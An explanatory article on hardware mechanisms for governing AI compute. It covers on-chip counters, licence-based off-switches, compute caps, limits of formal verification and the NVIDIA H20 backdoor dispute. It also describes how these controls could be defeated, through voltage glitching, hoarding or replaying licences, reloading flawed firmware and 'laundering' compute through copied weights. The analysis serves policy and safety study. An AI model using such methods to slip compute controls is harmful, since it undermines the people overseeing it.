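# What hardware-level mechanisms can and cannot enforce on AI behavior

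## What a chip can measure and what a rule about behavior requires

Hardware-level mechanisms are constraints and measurements built on circuits, keys burned into a chip at manufacture, signed firmware or physical sensors, so ordinary software on the same machine cannot change them. A household circuit breaker, for example, opens when the current passes a set value, regardless of which appliance is on the line. Industrial robots have had comparable devices for decades. More recently, researchers and legislators have proposed hardware-level mechanisms for the chips that run artificial intelligence.

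The interest in chips follows from how developers build large AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Developers do this on AI accelerators, chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) designed for that arithmetic. Computation is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas accelerators are physical objects from a handful of companies. The mechanisms it discusses would report or limit how much computation a training run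 used, which chips it connected, where a chip is, and whether its owner holds a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such proposals by readiness, from some that data centers could use today to others that are only concepts.

These proposals mostly concern quantities, places and identities. People also want AI systems to obey semantic rules, such as "do not help build a weapon" or "do not injure a person". Applying a semantic rule depends on the meaning, purpose or effect of an action, which no instrument measures directly. The perception gap is the difference between what a mechanism measures and the fact in the world that a rule is about.

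### From clock cycles to consequences

A single exchange with a chatbot can be described at several levels. The lowest is electrical. Sensors on the chip read voltages, currents, temperatures, and a clock that ticks a billion or more times a second. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a reference page for people who run computing clusters, lists the memory clock in megahertz, a performance state from P0 (maximum) to P12 (idle), the reasons a chip has slowed itself down, and counts of memory errors.

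The next level up is instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out. Since the Hopper generation of its GPUs, NVIDIA has offered an interface that breaks instructions down by number type (integers, and floating-point numbers of 16, 32 or 64 bits), as Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues describe in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026). The interface also covers matrix operations, the level above instructions, because the chips do most of that work in dedicated circuits called tensor cores, and a counter can record how busy those are. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* adds metrics for memory activity and traffic on the links between chips. Ansari reports that the H100, a Hopper accelerator, has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, link bandwidth and power.

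This data is extensive but coarse. The profiling figures are averages over an interval, and NVIDIA notes in its documentation that they do not identify the line of code, GPU program or instruction behind a value. An operator can see that the tensor cores were busy for most of the last second, but needs another source to find out what they were computing.

Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes in and puts out, are one level above the matrices. Software stores each token as an integer, so a circuit can in principle read tokens if it has the memory addresses where they are stored and the vocabulary that maps the integers to text. The circuit could then compare the tokens with a list of banned phrases, but it would block a newspaper article that contains one of the phrases and miss a paraphrase in Portuguese.

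A chip's registers don't hold the meaning of the text. Someone has to read the tokens or run a trained model over them to determine what they mean. That model may well run on the same chip, and the hardware may even force it to run, but its result comes from its training rather than from a hardware measurement.

The effect in the world is even further from what a chip can measure, since it depends on what people do with the answer, often much later. It can also depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a patient dies after a treatment, whether the treatment harmed the patient depends on what would have happened without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson showed in *Counterfactual harm* that any definition of harm based only on actual events will fail to identify harmful actions in some scenarios. In those scenarios, even a perfect recording of everything that happened would not settle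 whether an action was harmful.

### Measure, compare, decide, act

Enforcement has four steps. A mechanism measures a quantity, compares the reading with a stored value, determines whether to permit or refuse, and acts, for instance by cutting power, stopping the clock or withholding a key. A fuse performs all four steps with a single strip of metal.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. This class includes most of the hardware-based enforcement mechanisms in the literature of the time. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up at a definite point in a finite record. One example is "Send no message after reading a file." A monitor cannot enforce "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service," because no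 finite record can prove a breach, and halting the program would not deliver the service.

Even for safety properties, every relevant event must reach the monitor, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and the monitor must have enough control over the program to stop the violation. The ability to halt the program does not always meet the last condition. Halting can enforce a limit of 100 steps on how long anyone waits, since a halted program takes no more steps, but it cannot enforce a limit of 100 seconds, since time keeps passing after the program stops.

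Hardware is good at meeting the second and third of these conditions. A circuit can keep its count in a register that software cannot write to, and it can sit on the clock or power line. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters weak against a determined adversary because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. A better design could fix that, but it would not widen the range of things that can be measured in the first step.

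Schneider noticed a small version of the perception gap in ordinary software. The rule about messages works only if the event the monitor labels "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Someone who understands the system has to find them all, which a careful engineer can hope to do for "Send".

### Three rules for one model

Suppose a regulator wants to impose three rules on a developer: use at most 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model (the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk), run only the model whose hash is H, and never help anyone make a weapon.

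| Rule | Measure | Compare | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10²⁵ FLOP | Count operations on every chip in the run | Sum against the limit | Refuse at the limit | Halt the chips |
| Only the model with hash H | Compute the hash of the weight file | Result against H | Permit an exact match | Load the file or refuse |
| Never help make a weapon | Tokens at most | No stored value settles the matter | A trained model or a person judges | Withhold the answer |

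Applying the first rule is almost entirely arithmetic, except that someone has to identify which jobs on which chips belong to the same training run. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵. The limit therefore makes sense only for a total across thousands of chips.

The second rule needs some cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. The chip also needs a trustworthy copy of the approved hash, H, which it can get through a digital signature. The regulator uses a private key to compute a signature for the message "H is approved", and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private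 key signed the message and that it hasn't been altered. The public key, or data used to verify it, is part of the chip's root of trust, the key and circuitry fixed at manufacture that all its later security checks depend on.

With these parts, a chip can enforce the rule exactly, though proving to an outsider what the chip has loaded requires more. People judged the model earlier, when they tested it and decided to sign it. A match identifies the file but doesn't show how the model will behave. If the last digit of one weight is changed, the copy fails the check even though it would behave the same in practice. The approved file passes whatever anyone later asks the model.

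The third rule concerns what people ask, and the lower levels are of almost no help in enforcing it. For example, suppose a toy model has a single matrix whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4). Multiplying it by the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3), and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (2, 4). Each case takes four multiplications and two additions, in the same order, on the same stored weights. If (1, 0) stands for a permitted request and (0, 1) for a forbidden one, an operation counter records six operations for both.

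The same is true of real language models, which use thousands of much larger matrices. A model with N weights is usually estimated to use about 2N FLOP per token, so one with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, whichever token it is. If one user asks how to store ammonium nitrate fertilizer safely and another asks how to turn it into a bomb, the chip runs the same matrix multiplications on different numbers, provided the two questions are the same length and so are the two answers.

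The physical traces differ slightly. Some models route different tokens through different blocks of weights, power draw varies slightly with the bit patterns, and a refusal is usually shorter than an answer. To use these differences to detect text about weapons, someone would have to collect examples, label them and train a classifier, and the judgment of what counts would come from the labels. Even a system that understood text perfectly could not always infer the user's intent, since a fire inspector and an arsonist can type the same sentence.

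### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that no checker, in hardware or software, could determine in advance whether an AI system will follow a rule about its behavior. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, rather than properties of its code. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

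Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the proof idea with a program that might open a safe. Suppose a checker could always tell from a program's code whether it will ever open the safe. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A internally and opens the safe when A finishes. The new program opens the safe exactly if A finishes, so the checker could determine whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

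*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify that a general AI system behaves safely on every possible input. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to business agents and gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting a program's behavior from its code, but it does not rule out stopping a program at the forbidden step or checking the finite record of a finished run for a well-defined event. In the refund example, a payment system can keep a running total and decline any refund that would push the total over the limit. This enforces the rule on every agent, whatever its code, without predicting what the agent will do. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that run-time monitors observe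 effects when the damage may already have occurred. That objection is fair for a monitor that only keeps a log, but the payment system blocks the refund before any money is paid. The cap on FLOP works the same way.

The theorem also does not rule out verifying restricted programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it does not exclude deciding the question for some particular function, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the ground up instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Working software already does a modest version of this. The Linux kernel's checker for small add-on programs (eBPF) admits only those it can prove safe, which means it also rejects some safe ones. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits the computation each transaction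 can use.

A language model that produces at most a fixed number of tokens is a restricted program too, because it always finishes. Testing it on every input is possible in principle but not in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens. Pérez-Acle shows more generally that under a time budget every question about forbidden steps becomes decidable, but any checker that is always right must, on some programs, take about as long as running the program would. These are programs that run the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, a test run of 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones at the greatest length tried, and a run of 128 steps missed none. Because the programs were random, these results don't estimate how well a check would work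 against someone trying to beat it.

In Rice's theorem, "semantic" refers to a program's input-output behavior, not to the meaning of words. "Never print the digit 7" is a semantic property in this sense, and a comparator on the output line can easily enforce it. A comparator can't enforce "Never help anyone make a weapon" because nobody has reduced "help" and "weapon" to a definite set of outputs. This is a separate problem from the one Rice's theorem describes, since the theorem applies only to properties that are already precisely defined.

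### Young's case for physical bounds

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, makes one argument about specifying concepts like harm and another about interpreting instructions. Young concludes that hardware should limit what an AI agent can do.

The argument about specification uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and I the specification that the AI system works from. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is to begin with; for a yes-or-no matter with even odds it is one bit. The mutual information I(O;I) is the part of that uncertainty which the specification removes, or H(O) − H(O|I). (The letter I does double duty.) Young's claim is that for an ambiguous external concept

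I(O;I) < H(O),

which is the same as H(O|I) > 0: someone who has the specification in full will still be unsure about some cases.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, and the premise that O is external to the specification. The standard result yields only "less than or equal", and the two sides can be equal. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a written note of the outcome carries the whole bit. The strict inequality therefore comes from the premise, which is already close to the conclusion. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) explicitly limits the impossibility to systems where harm is external to the specification.

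The premise is plausible as a description of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls philosophers' attempts to explain harm "a mess", and counts over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) nevertheless suggests a definition that a computer could check against a model of the world. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and some alternative event would have led to a better one. However, people have to supply the default and the scale for comparing outcomes, and they could get either wrong.

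Young's inequality does not give the size of the gap left by an incomplete specification. Suppose half of all cases are harmful. A specification that gives the right answer in 90 percent of cases of either type carries about 0.53 bits out of 1, and one that is right in 99 percent carries about 0.92. Both satisfy the inequality, though the second might be very useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives, under its assumptions, a minimum number of bits that a written objective must share with the true one before an agent can reach a given level of real value. This minimum rises with the level. A result of that form can help a designer estimate how good a specification needs to be.

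Young's other argument concerns whether a system can check its own reading of its instructions. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), a set of instructions contains n ambiguous terms with two readings each, plus constraints on which readings can go together. The task is to determine whether any of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfies all the constraints. Young proves this NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into it, with each true-or-false variable becoming an ambiguous term and each clause a constraint. Checking a proposed combination is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every instance.

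Young's example has three terms. "Helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Giving users what they request is incompatible with not recording conversations, and correcting misconceptions requires the best-interests reading of "helpful". These constraints leave five of the eight combinations. A consistency check would therefore quickly confirm that a consistent reading exists, but it would not choose among the five policies. Young recognizes this and conjectures that establishing a unique reading is even harder than checking consistency, but more computing time would not reveal which of the five the rules' writers intended.

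The hardness result also concerns worst cases. Twenty terms give about a million combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. Young suggests that a system that answers quickly cannot have completely verified its instructions, but this follows only when the instructions are long and highly interdependent. Young answers the objection that typical cases may be easy by saying that attackers look for the hard ones. In the formal model, though, the difficulty comes from the rules, which the developer writes, while an attacker usually controls only the requests. Young's advice to write modular rules with few dependencies is in effect a way to avoid the worst case.

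Approximate judgment can still be useful despite both results. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio (2024) also accepts that nobody can test every context, and proposes that a system estimate a bound on the probability of harm for each action and decline the action if the bound is too high. The system would consider several interpretations of a rule, weighted by their probability, to avoid committing to a wrong one. The proposal still needs a source of data about harm, which Bengio leaves to future work.

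Young proposes limiting speed, force and reach in hardware, as a circuit breaker limits current, so that no argument or trick can override the limit. Young presents this as a complement to software, and it has obvious appeal for machines that move, because a slow arm with little force does less damage whatever has gone wrong in its program. The method works because the damage grows with a quantity that a sensor can measure, but the harm a text can do doesn't grow with any such quantity. A 500-token answer from the 70-billion-weight model takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than a tenth of a second of an H100's peak output, so a computation limit tight enough to prevent a dangerous answer of that length would prevent every other answer of that length.

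A physical limit is also a specification of harm, and Young's inequality implies that it is an incomplete one. A push that is harmless on a level floor can kill at the top of a staircase, and the force sensor gives the same reading in both places. Young leaves open whether such limits could reduce the number of situations that software has to judge, perhaps enough to make verification tractable. That seems likely for a robot arm behind a fence, because the fence removes most of the situations in which a person could be in the way.

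## Off-switches built into AI chips

Of all the limits on an AI chip, an off-switch requires the least interpretation of what the chip is doing. A circuit checks for a valid operating licence, which is a signed message that lets the chip do a fixed amount of work. If there is none, the circuit stops the chip, whatever program it is running.

An "off" command sent from outside would be unreliable, because a smuggled chip may be in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. The chip stops unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Each renewal has five steps:

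1. A circuit on the chip generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
3. The circuit verifies the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of the chip's wiring.
4. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the circuit adds a set amount to a counter, the usage allowance.
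5. Every operation that passes through the circuit takes one off the counter. At zero, the circuit halts the logic it controls.

The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner gains nothing by restarting it. An old licence can't be reused because it works only with the old nonce. Petrie estimates that the chance of a new nonce repeating an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. The only key on the chip is the public key, so the chip holds no secret worth extracting.

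### Thousands of security blocks

A single checking circuit would be easy to defeat. An attacker could rewire it, or disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment so that the circuit skips the check. Petrie's design instead spreads thousands of independent copies, called security blocks, across the chip and gives each a small but essential job. A block might route data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. Without a licence, it stops routing them, and a fault in any one part of the chip spoils the whole computation.

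The blocks are small. The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks would be

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5 percent. This is a small cost in transistors, although Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the layout of the chip.

Having many blocks helps the defender as long as they fail independently. If an attacker's trick works on 99 percent of blocks, the chance of it working on 1,000 blocks at once is about 4 in 100,000. But having more blocks also makes a legitimate owner's chip more likely to be faulty. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that keeps it shut, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks will be faulty. Petrie responds that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other circuits they reuse across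 a chip.

A shared flaw would be more serious. If someone broke the signature algorithm, every block that relied on it would open, and no update could change a key that is part of the wiring. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use signatures designed to resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each challenge would list 50 positions, and the licence would have to contain the bits at those positions.

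After five years and about 100 licences, up to half of the secret would be public, so an attacker would typically have to guess 25 bits. Petrie estimates this would take a year at one guess a second. That figure is for an average challenge, but an attacker who can request a new challenge before each guess will sometimes get one that involves mostly known bits, which cuts the expected time to a few weeks. A longer secret would fix the problem.

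Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and ideally a hostile state with its own chip designers. The case for the design is based on analysis rather than tests of a manufactured chip. One argument is that the common ion-beam tools for editing finished circuits are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips.

### Offline Licensing and firmware versions

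Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scheme called Offline Licensing in January 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the scheme combines licences, meters and throttling actions. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. When the licensed amount is used up, the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity is less disruptive for an owner whose renewal arrives late, but it also leaves a smuggler with some usable computing power. If unlicensed chips ran at 1 percent of normal speed, 10,000 of them would still do the work of 100 chips at full speed.

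Intel already sells licences of a related kind. Customers of its On Demand program pay to unlock functions on chips they have bought.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of Offline Licensing that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the identity number matches its own, and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last less than twelve days at a billion cycles a second.

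Petrie chose clock cycles because the aim was only to enable or disable a chip. For the same reason, the firmware is probably simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish between kinds of workload.

A firmware off-switch is attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated that it could reach chips within a year, including chips already sold, while a hardware version would take two to four years. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary features, including a check that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and protection against reinstalling older versions.

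But the firmware version is easier to defeat. If the manufacturer ever signs a flawed release, any chip last updated before that release can load it and keep using it indefinitely. Owners could also save up licences and use them after the authority stops issuing new ones. Petrie's later design prevents this by making each licence answer a challenge from the chip. The chip also has to record used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If so, the authority would have to issue fewer, larger licences, and a chip would run for longer after being refused a new one.

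### What a refused licence stops

All these designs block computation unless the chip has a valid licence. The circuit can do this without information about what the computation is for, but the authority needs that information to decide whether to sign a licence. Petrie's 2025 paper treats that decision as out of scope. The firmware paper suggests that applicants could state who they are, where the chips are and what they want them for, but the chip can't confirm the stated purpose.

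Refusing a licence is also a blunt measure, because it stops everything the chip does. A cloud company may rent the same accelerator to a hospital and a bank on the same day. Some GPUs are in self-driving cars and other machines where a sudden loss of computing power is dangerous.

A chip runs until its allowance is gone, and Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. An emergency stop would therefore take days. During that delay, each H100 in a group running the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section would process about 60 million tokens a day at a tenth of its peak speed.

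Meanwhile, someone could copy the model, which at two bytes per weight is a 140-gigabyte file that takes about two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The copy will run on any chips with enough memory that have a valid licence or no lock at all. An authority that discovers a dangerous model can therefore stop the chips it knows about, but copies could still run on others. To prevent that, it would have to refuse licences to everyone who might have a copy, or find another way to learn which model each chip is running. The allowance on one chip also doesn't show how much computation a developer has used across thousands of them.

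Petrie mentions a possible extension in which a licence would permit only particular model weights. The chip would then apply a rule like the hash rule in the previous section.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. According to the regulator, unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to comply with American limits on chip exports to China. The Trump administration had blocked its sale there in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

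On July 21, before the accusation, China's Ministry of State Security had warned more broadly that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden backdoors, and had suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by August 12 Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of firms from using the H20, especially for government work.

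NVIDIA denied that anyone could access or control its chips remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a hardwired switch is a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Its historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide encryption while keeping a way in for its own agencies, and which researchers found to have fundamental flaws. NVIDIA compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and said it preferred software that customers run knowingly and by choice.

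The regulator's announcement contained little technical detail. Commenters on security expert Schneier's post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) doubted that a shutdown command could reach a GPU in a data center that blocks outside connections. One noted that regular "stay alive" messages would work, but that the owner would easily notice them. This is a good reason to think that the H20 doesn't have the kind of operating licence Petrie describes, which the owner has to renew every few days, but a hidden trigger that has never fired is much harder to rule out.

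NVIDIA's arguments are stronger against secret remote access than against open licensing. Petrie's blocks accept no shutdown command, and the proposal calls for outside investigation of the design and manufacture. The parking-brake objection still applies in full, because the owner cannot overrule the authority. NVIDIA has also moved partly away from leaving the choice to customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must now use NVIDIA's software to prove where their GPUs are, a requirement that covers location but not shutdown.

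### Foster's plan for compulsory licences

Since at least May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has wanted a rule to prevent exported chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he planned to have regulators write that rule and a technically easier one to verify where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, which he and a Republican colleague introduced in May 2025, deals with location.

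Foster returned to licensing in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) describes his plan for a 2027 bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check for a valid licence before a chip could connect. Foster also said that NVIDIA's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". That remark was about the location requirements, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it, so it is weak evidence that the company could or would build a licensing system.

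If "connect" means joining an outside network, a check at that point would not affect a smuggled cluster running on a private network. A check inside the chip, as in Petrie's designs, would stop the computation itself.

An authority enforcing export controls has a fairly easy decision to make. It needs to know who owns a chip and whether that owner has permission to have it, and it can mostly find both in a register. The decision is much harder if the authority wants to refuse licences because of what people do with the chips.

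Another American bill would not require any change to the chip. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Such an order can target one model and leave the rest of a data center running, but it works only if the company obeys.

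### Who holds the switch

Petrie argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. A regulator would decide instead, and the chipmaker could deliver the licences through its existing servers. This removes the chipmaker's conflict of interest but gives a government great power over everyone who uses the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such centralized control could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedoms. The critic struct (2024) compares hardware governance to digital rights management, which restricts how people can use films and music they have bought.

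The usual reply is to divide the power to license chips. Petrie suggests giving keys to several regulators and having a chip accept a licence only if, say, two-thirds of them had signed it. The regulators could belong to different governments that are parties to an international agreement. No single government could then license its own forbidden project, and a thief would have to steal several keys.

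The division has a drawback, because the chips stop by default. If a licence needs signatures from m of n key holders, any n − m + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. With nine governments and six required signatures, a thief needs six keys, but four governments can shut down everyone's chips. With three required signatures, a thief needs only three keys, but a shutdown takes seven governments. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but an abusive shutdown easier.

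An attacker could also destroy every copy of the private keys, and the chips would then stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, special hardware to store the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys would also limit the damage from a theft, which matters because the manufacturer cannot replace a public key wired into a finished chip. NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure therefore applies more to the institution that holds the keys than to the chip, which has thousands of blocks.

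Requiring approval from several governments only partly answers the sovereignty objection. If China held one of the nine keys in the example, it would have a say in each licence, but it couldn't prevent four other governments from stopping chips in Chinese hospitals and banks. It would also need assurance that the blocks contain no other functions. Petrie proposes that independent auditors check the design and that a random sample of finished chips be taken apart and imaged. Even routine renewal could worry operators who keep their data center's machines off the internet, because the chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers that could conceal other data. A country that finds this unacceptable can, as the Chinese ministry suggested, use its own chips, which a foreign authority cannot switch off.

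The last difficulty is the existing stock of chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued through the two to four years needed to bring security blocks to market, the unprotected stock would grow by a factor of between 5 and 28. Once every new chip had the blocks, the older chips would fall to about 8 percent of the total within three years, but they could still run a copied model.

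A firmware update could cover some of these chips sooner, if their owners install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of future purchases, and that chips could send signed reports to show that they have it. That would probably work for large cloud companies, which want to keep buying chips. Smugglers already buy outside official channels, so they would have little reason to install the update.

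## Caps on computation

A limit on training has to cover every chip in the run, whereas an operating licence meters one chip. The usual measure is the total FLOP that went into the finished model. Ansari notes that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that hardware in the chips could let developers prove these figures.

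### Counting on one chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests several ways for a chip to count the operations it performs. The most direct is to use performance counters, which the H100 already has. Ansari describes an idea from RAND to add logic that compares these counters with a maximum set in a licence. However, a plain count depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so two chips running at full speed for a month in different formats can record very different totals.

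Another method is to read the kernels, the small programs that an accelerator runs one after another. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion, so a checker given the matrix sizes can add up the work without a counter. This is reliable only if the chip runs the same kernels the checker read. Some programs also repeat a step until the data meet a condition, and their code alone doesn't give the number of operations. Petrie and Aarne would handle this by logging operations as the chip performs them.

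Electricity use gives a rougher estimate of computation. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. If it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at that power, it does about 570 billion per joule. But a chip waiting for data from memory can still draw hundreds of watts while doing far less arithmetic, so an energy meter is better for estimating the most computation a chip could have done than the amount it actually did.

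With any of these methods, the chip can sign its reading, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. The signature identifies the chip but doesn't make the meter accurate. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

### From one chip to a training run

Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its peak. Then 10²⁵ FLOP take

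10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or some 290,000 days of one chip's time. A developer with 10,000 chips needs 29 days. At the end of the run, each chip's counter reads about 10²¹. So does the counter of a chip in the next building that spent the same 29 days answering chatbot requests at the same rate.

The easiest way to tell training from inference is to ask the developer, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could easily lie. A company with its own data center could report that 80 percent of its chips were doing inference when all of them were training one model. It could also describe one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

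Their alternative is a tally that travels with the data. It relies on an interlock, a proposed component that all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass through. The processor that would keep the tally is the subject of a later section. The procedure is:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The interlock gives the accelerator a new session number and sets its count to zero.
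3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session it already lists, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Petrie and Aarne use an example to explain why the log needs a separate entry for each accelerator. In their example, accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back.

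| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's total is now 3,000, which is correct. If each accelerator kept only one running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Chips in a real cluster exchange results constantly, so this double counting would soon make the total meaningless.

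The log is small. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million sources, whereas accelerators typically send each other gigabytes. If a chip sends out a long stream of data while still computing, later operations could affect the end of the stream. The interlock would therefore declare a margin for these operations in advance and halt the stream if the chip exceeded it. A signed certificate with the full log can accompany a finished model when it leaves the cluster.

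The total can be too high, because it includes all computation that could have influenced the model. If a chip runs a weather forecast and then joins a training run without a restart, the forecast counts toward the model's total. The total can also be too low, because a chip that produces only failed attempts at a training example, and never sends anything on, adds nothing to it.

### Data from outside

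A developer could try to evade the cap by training a model up to the limit, copying the weights to a disk, and loading them into a fresh cluster as "data". Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering", and propose delaying outside data unless it comes with an auditor's explanation.

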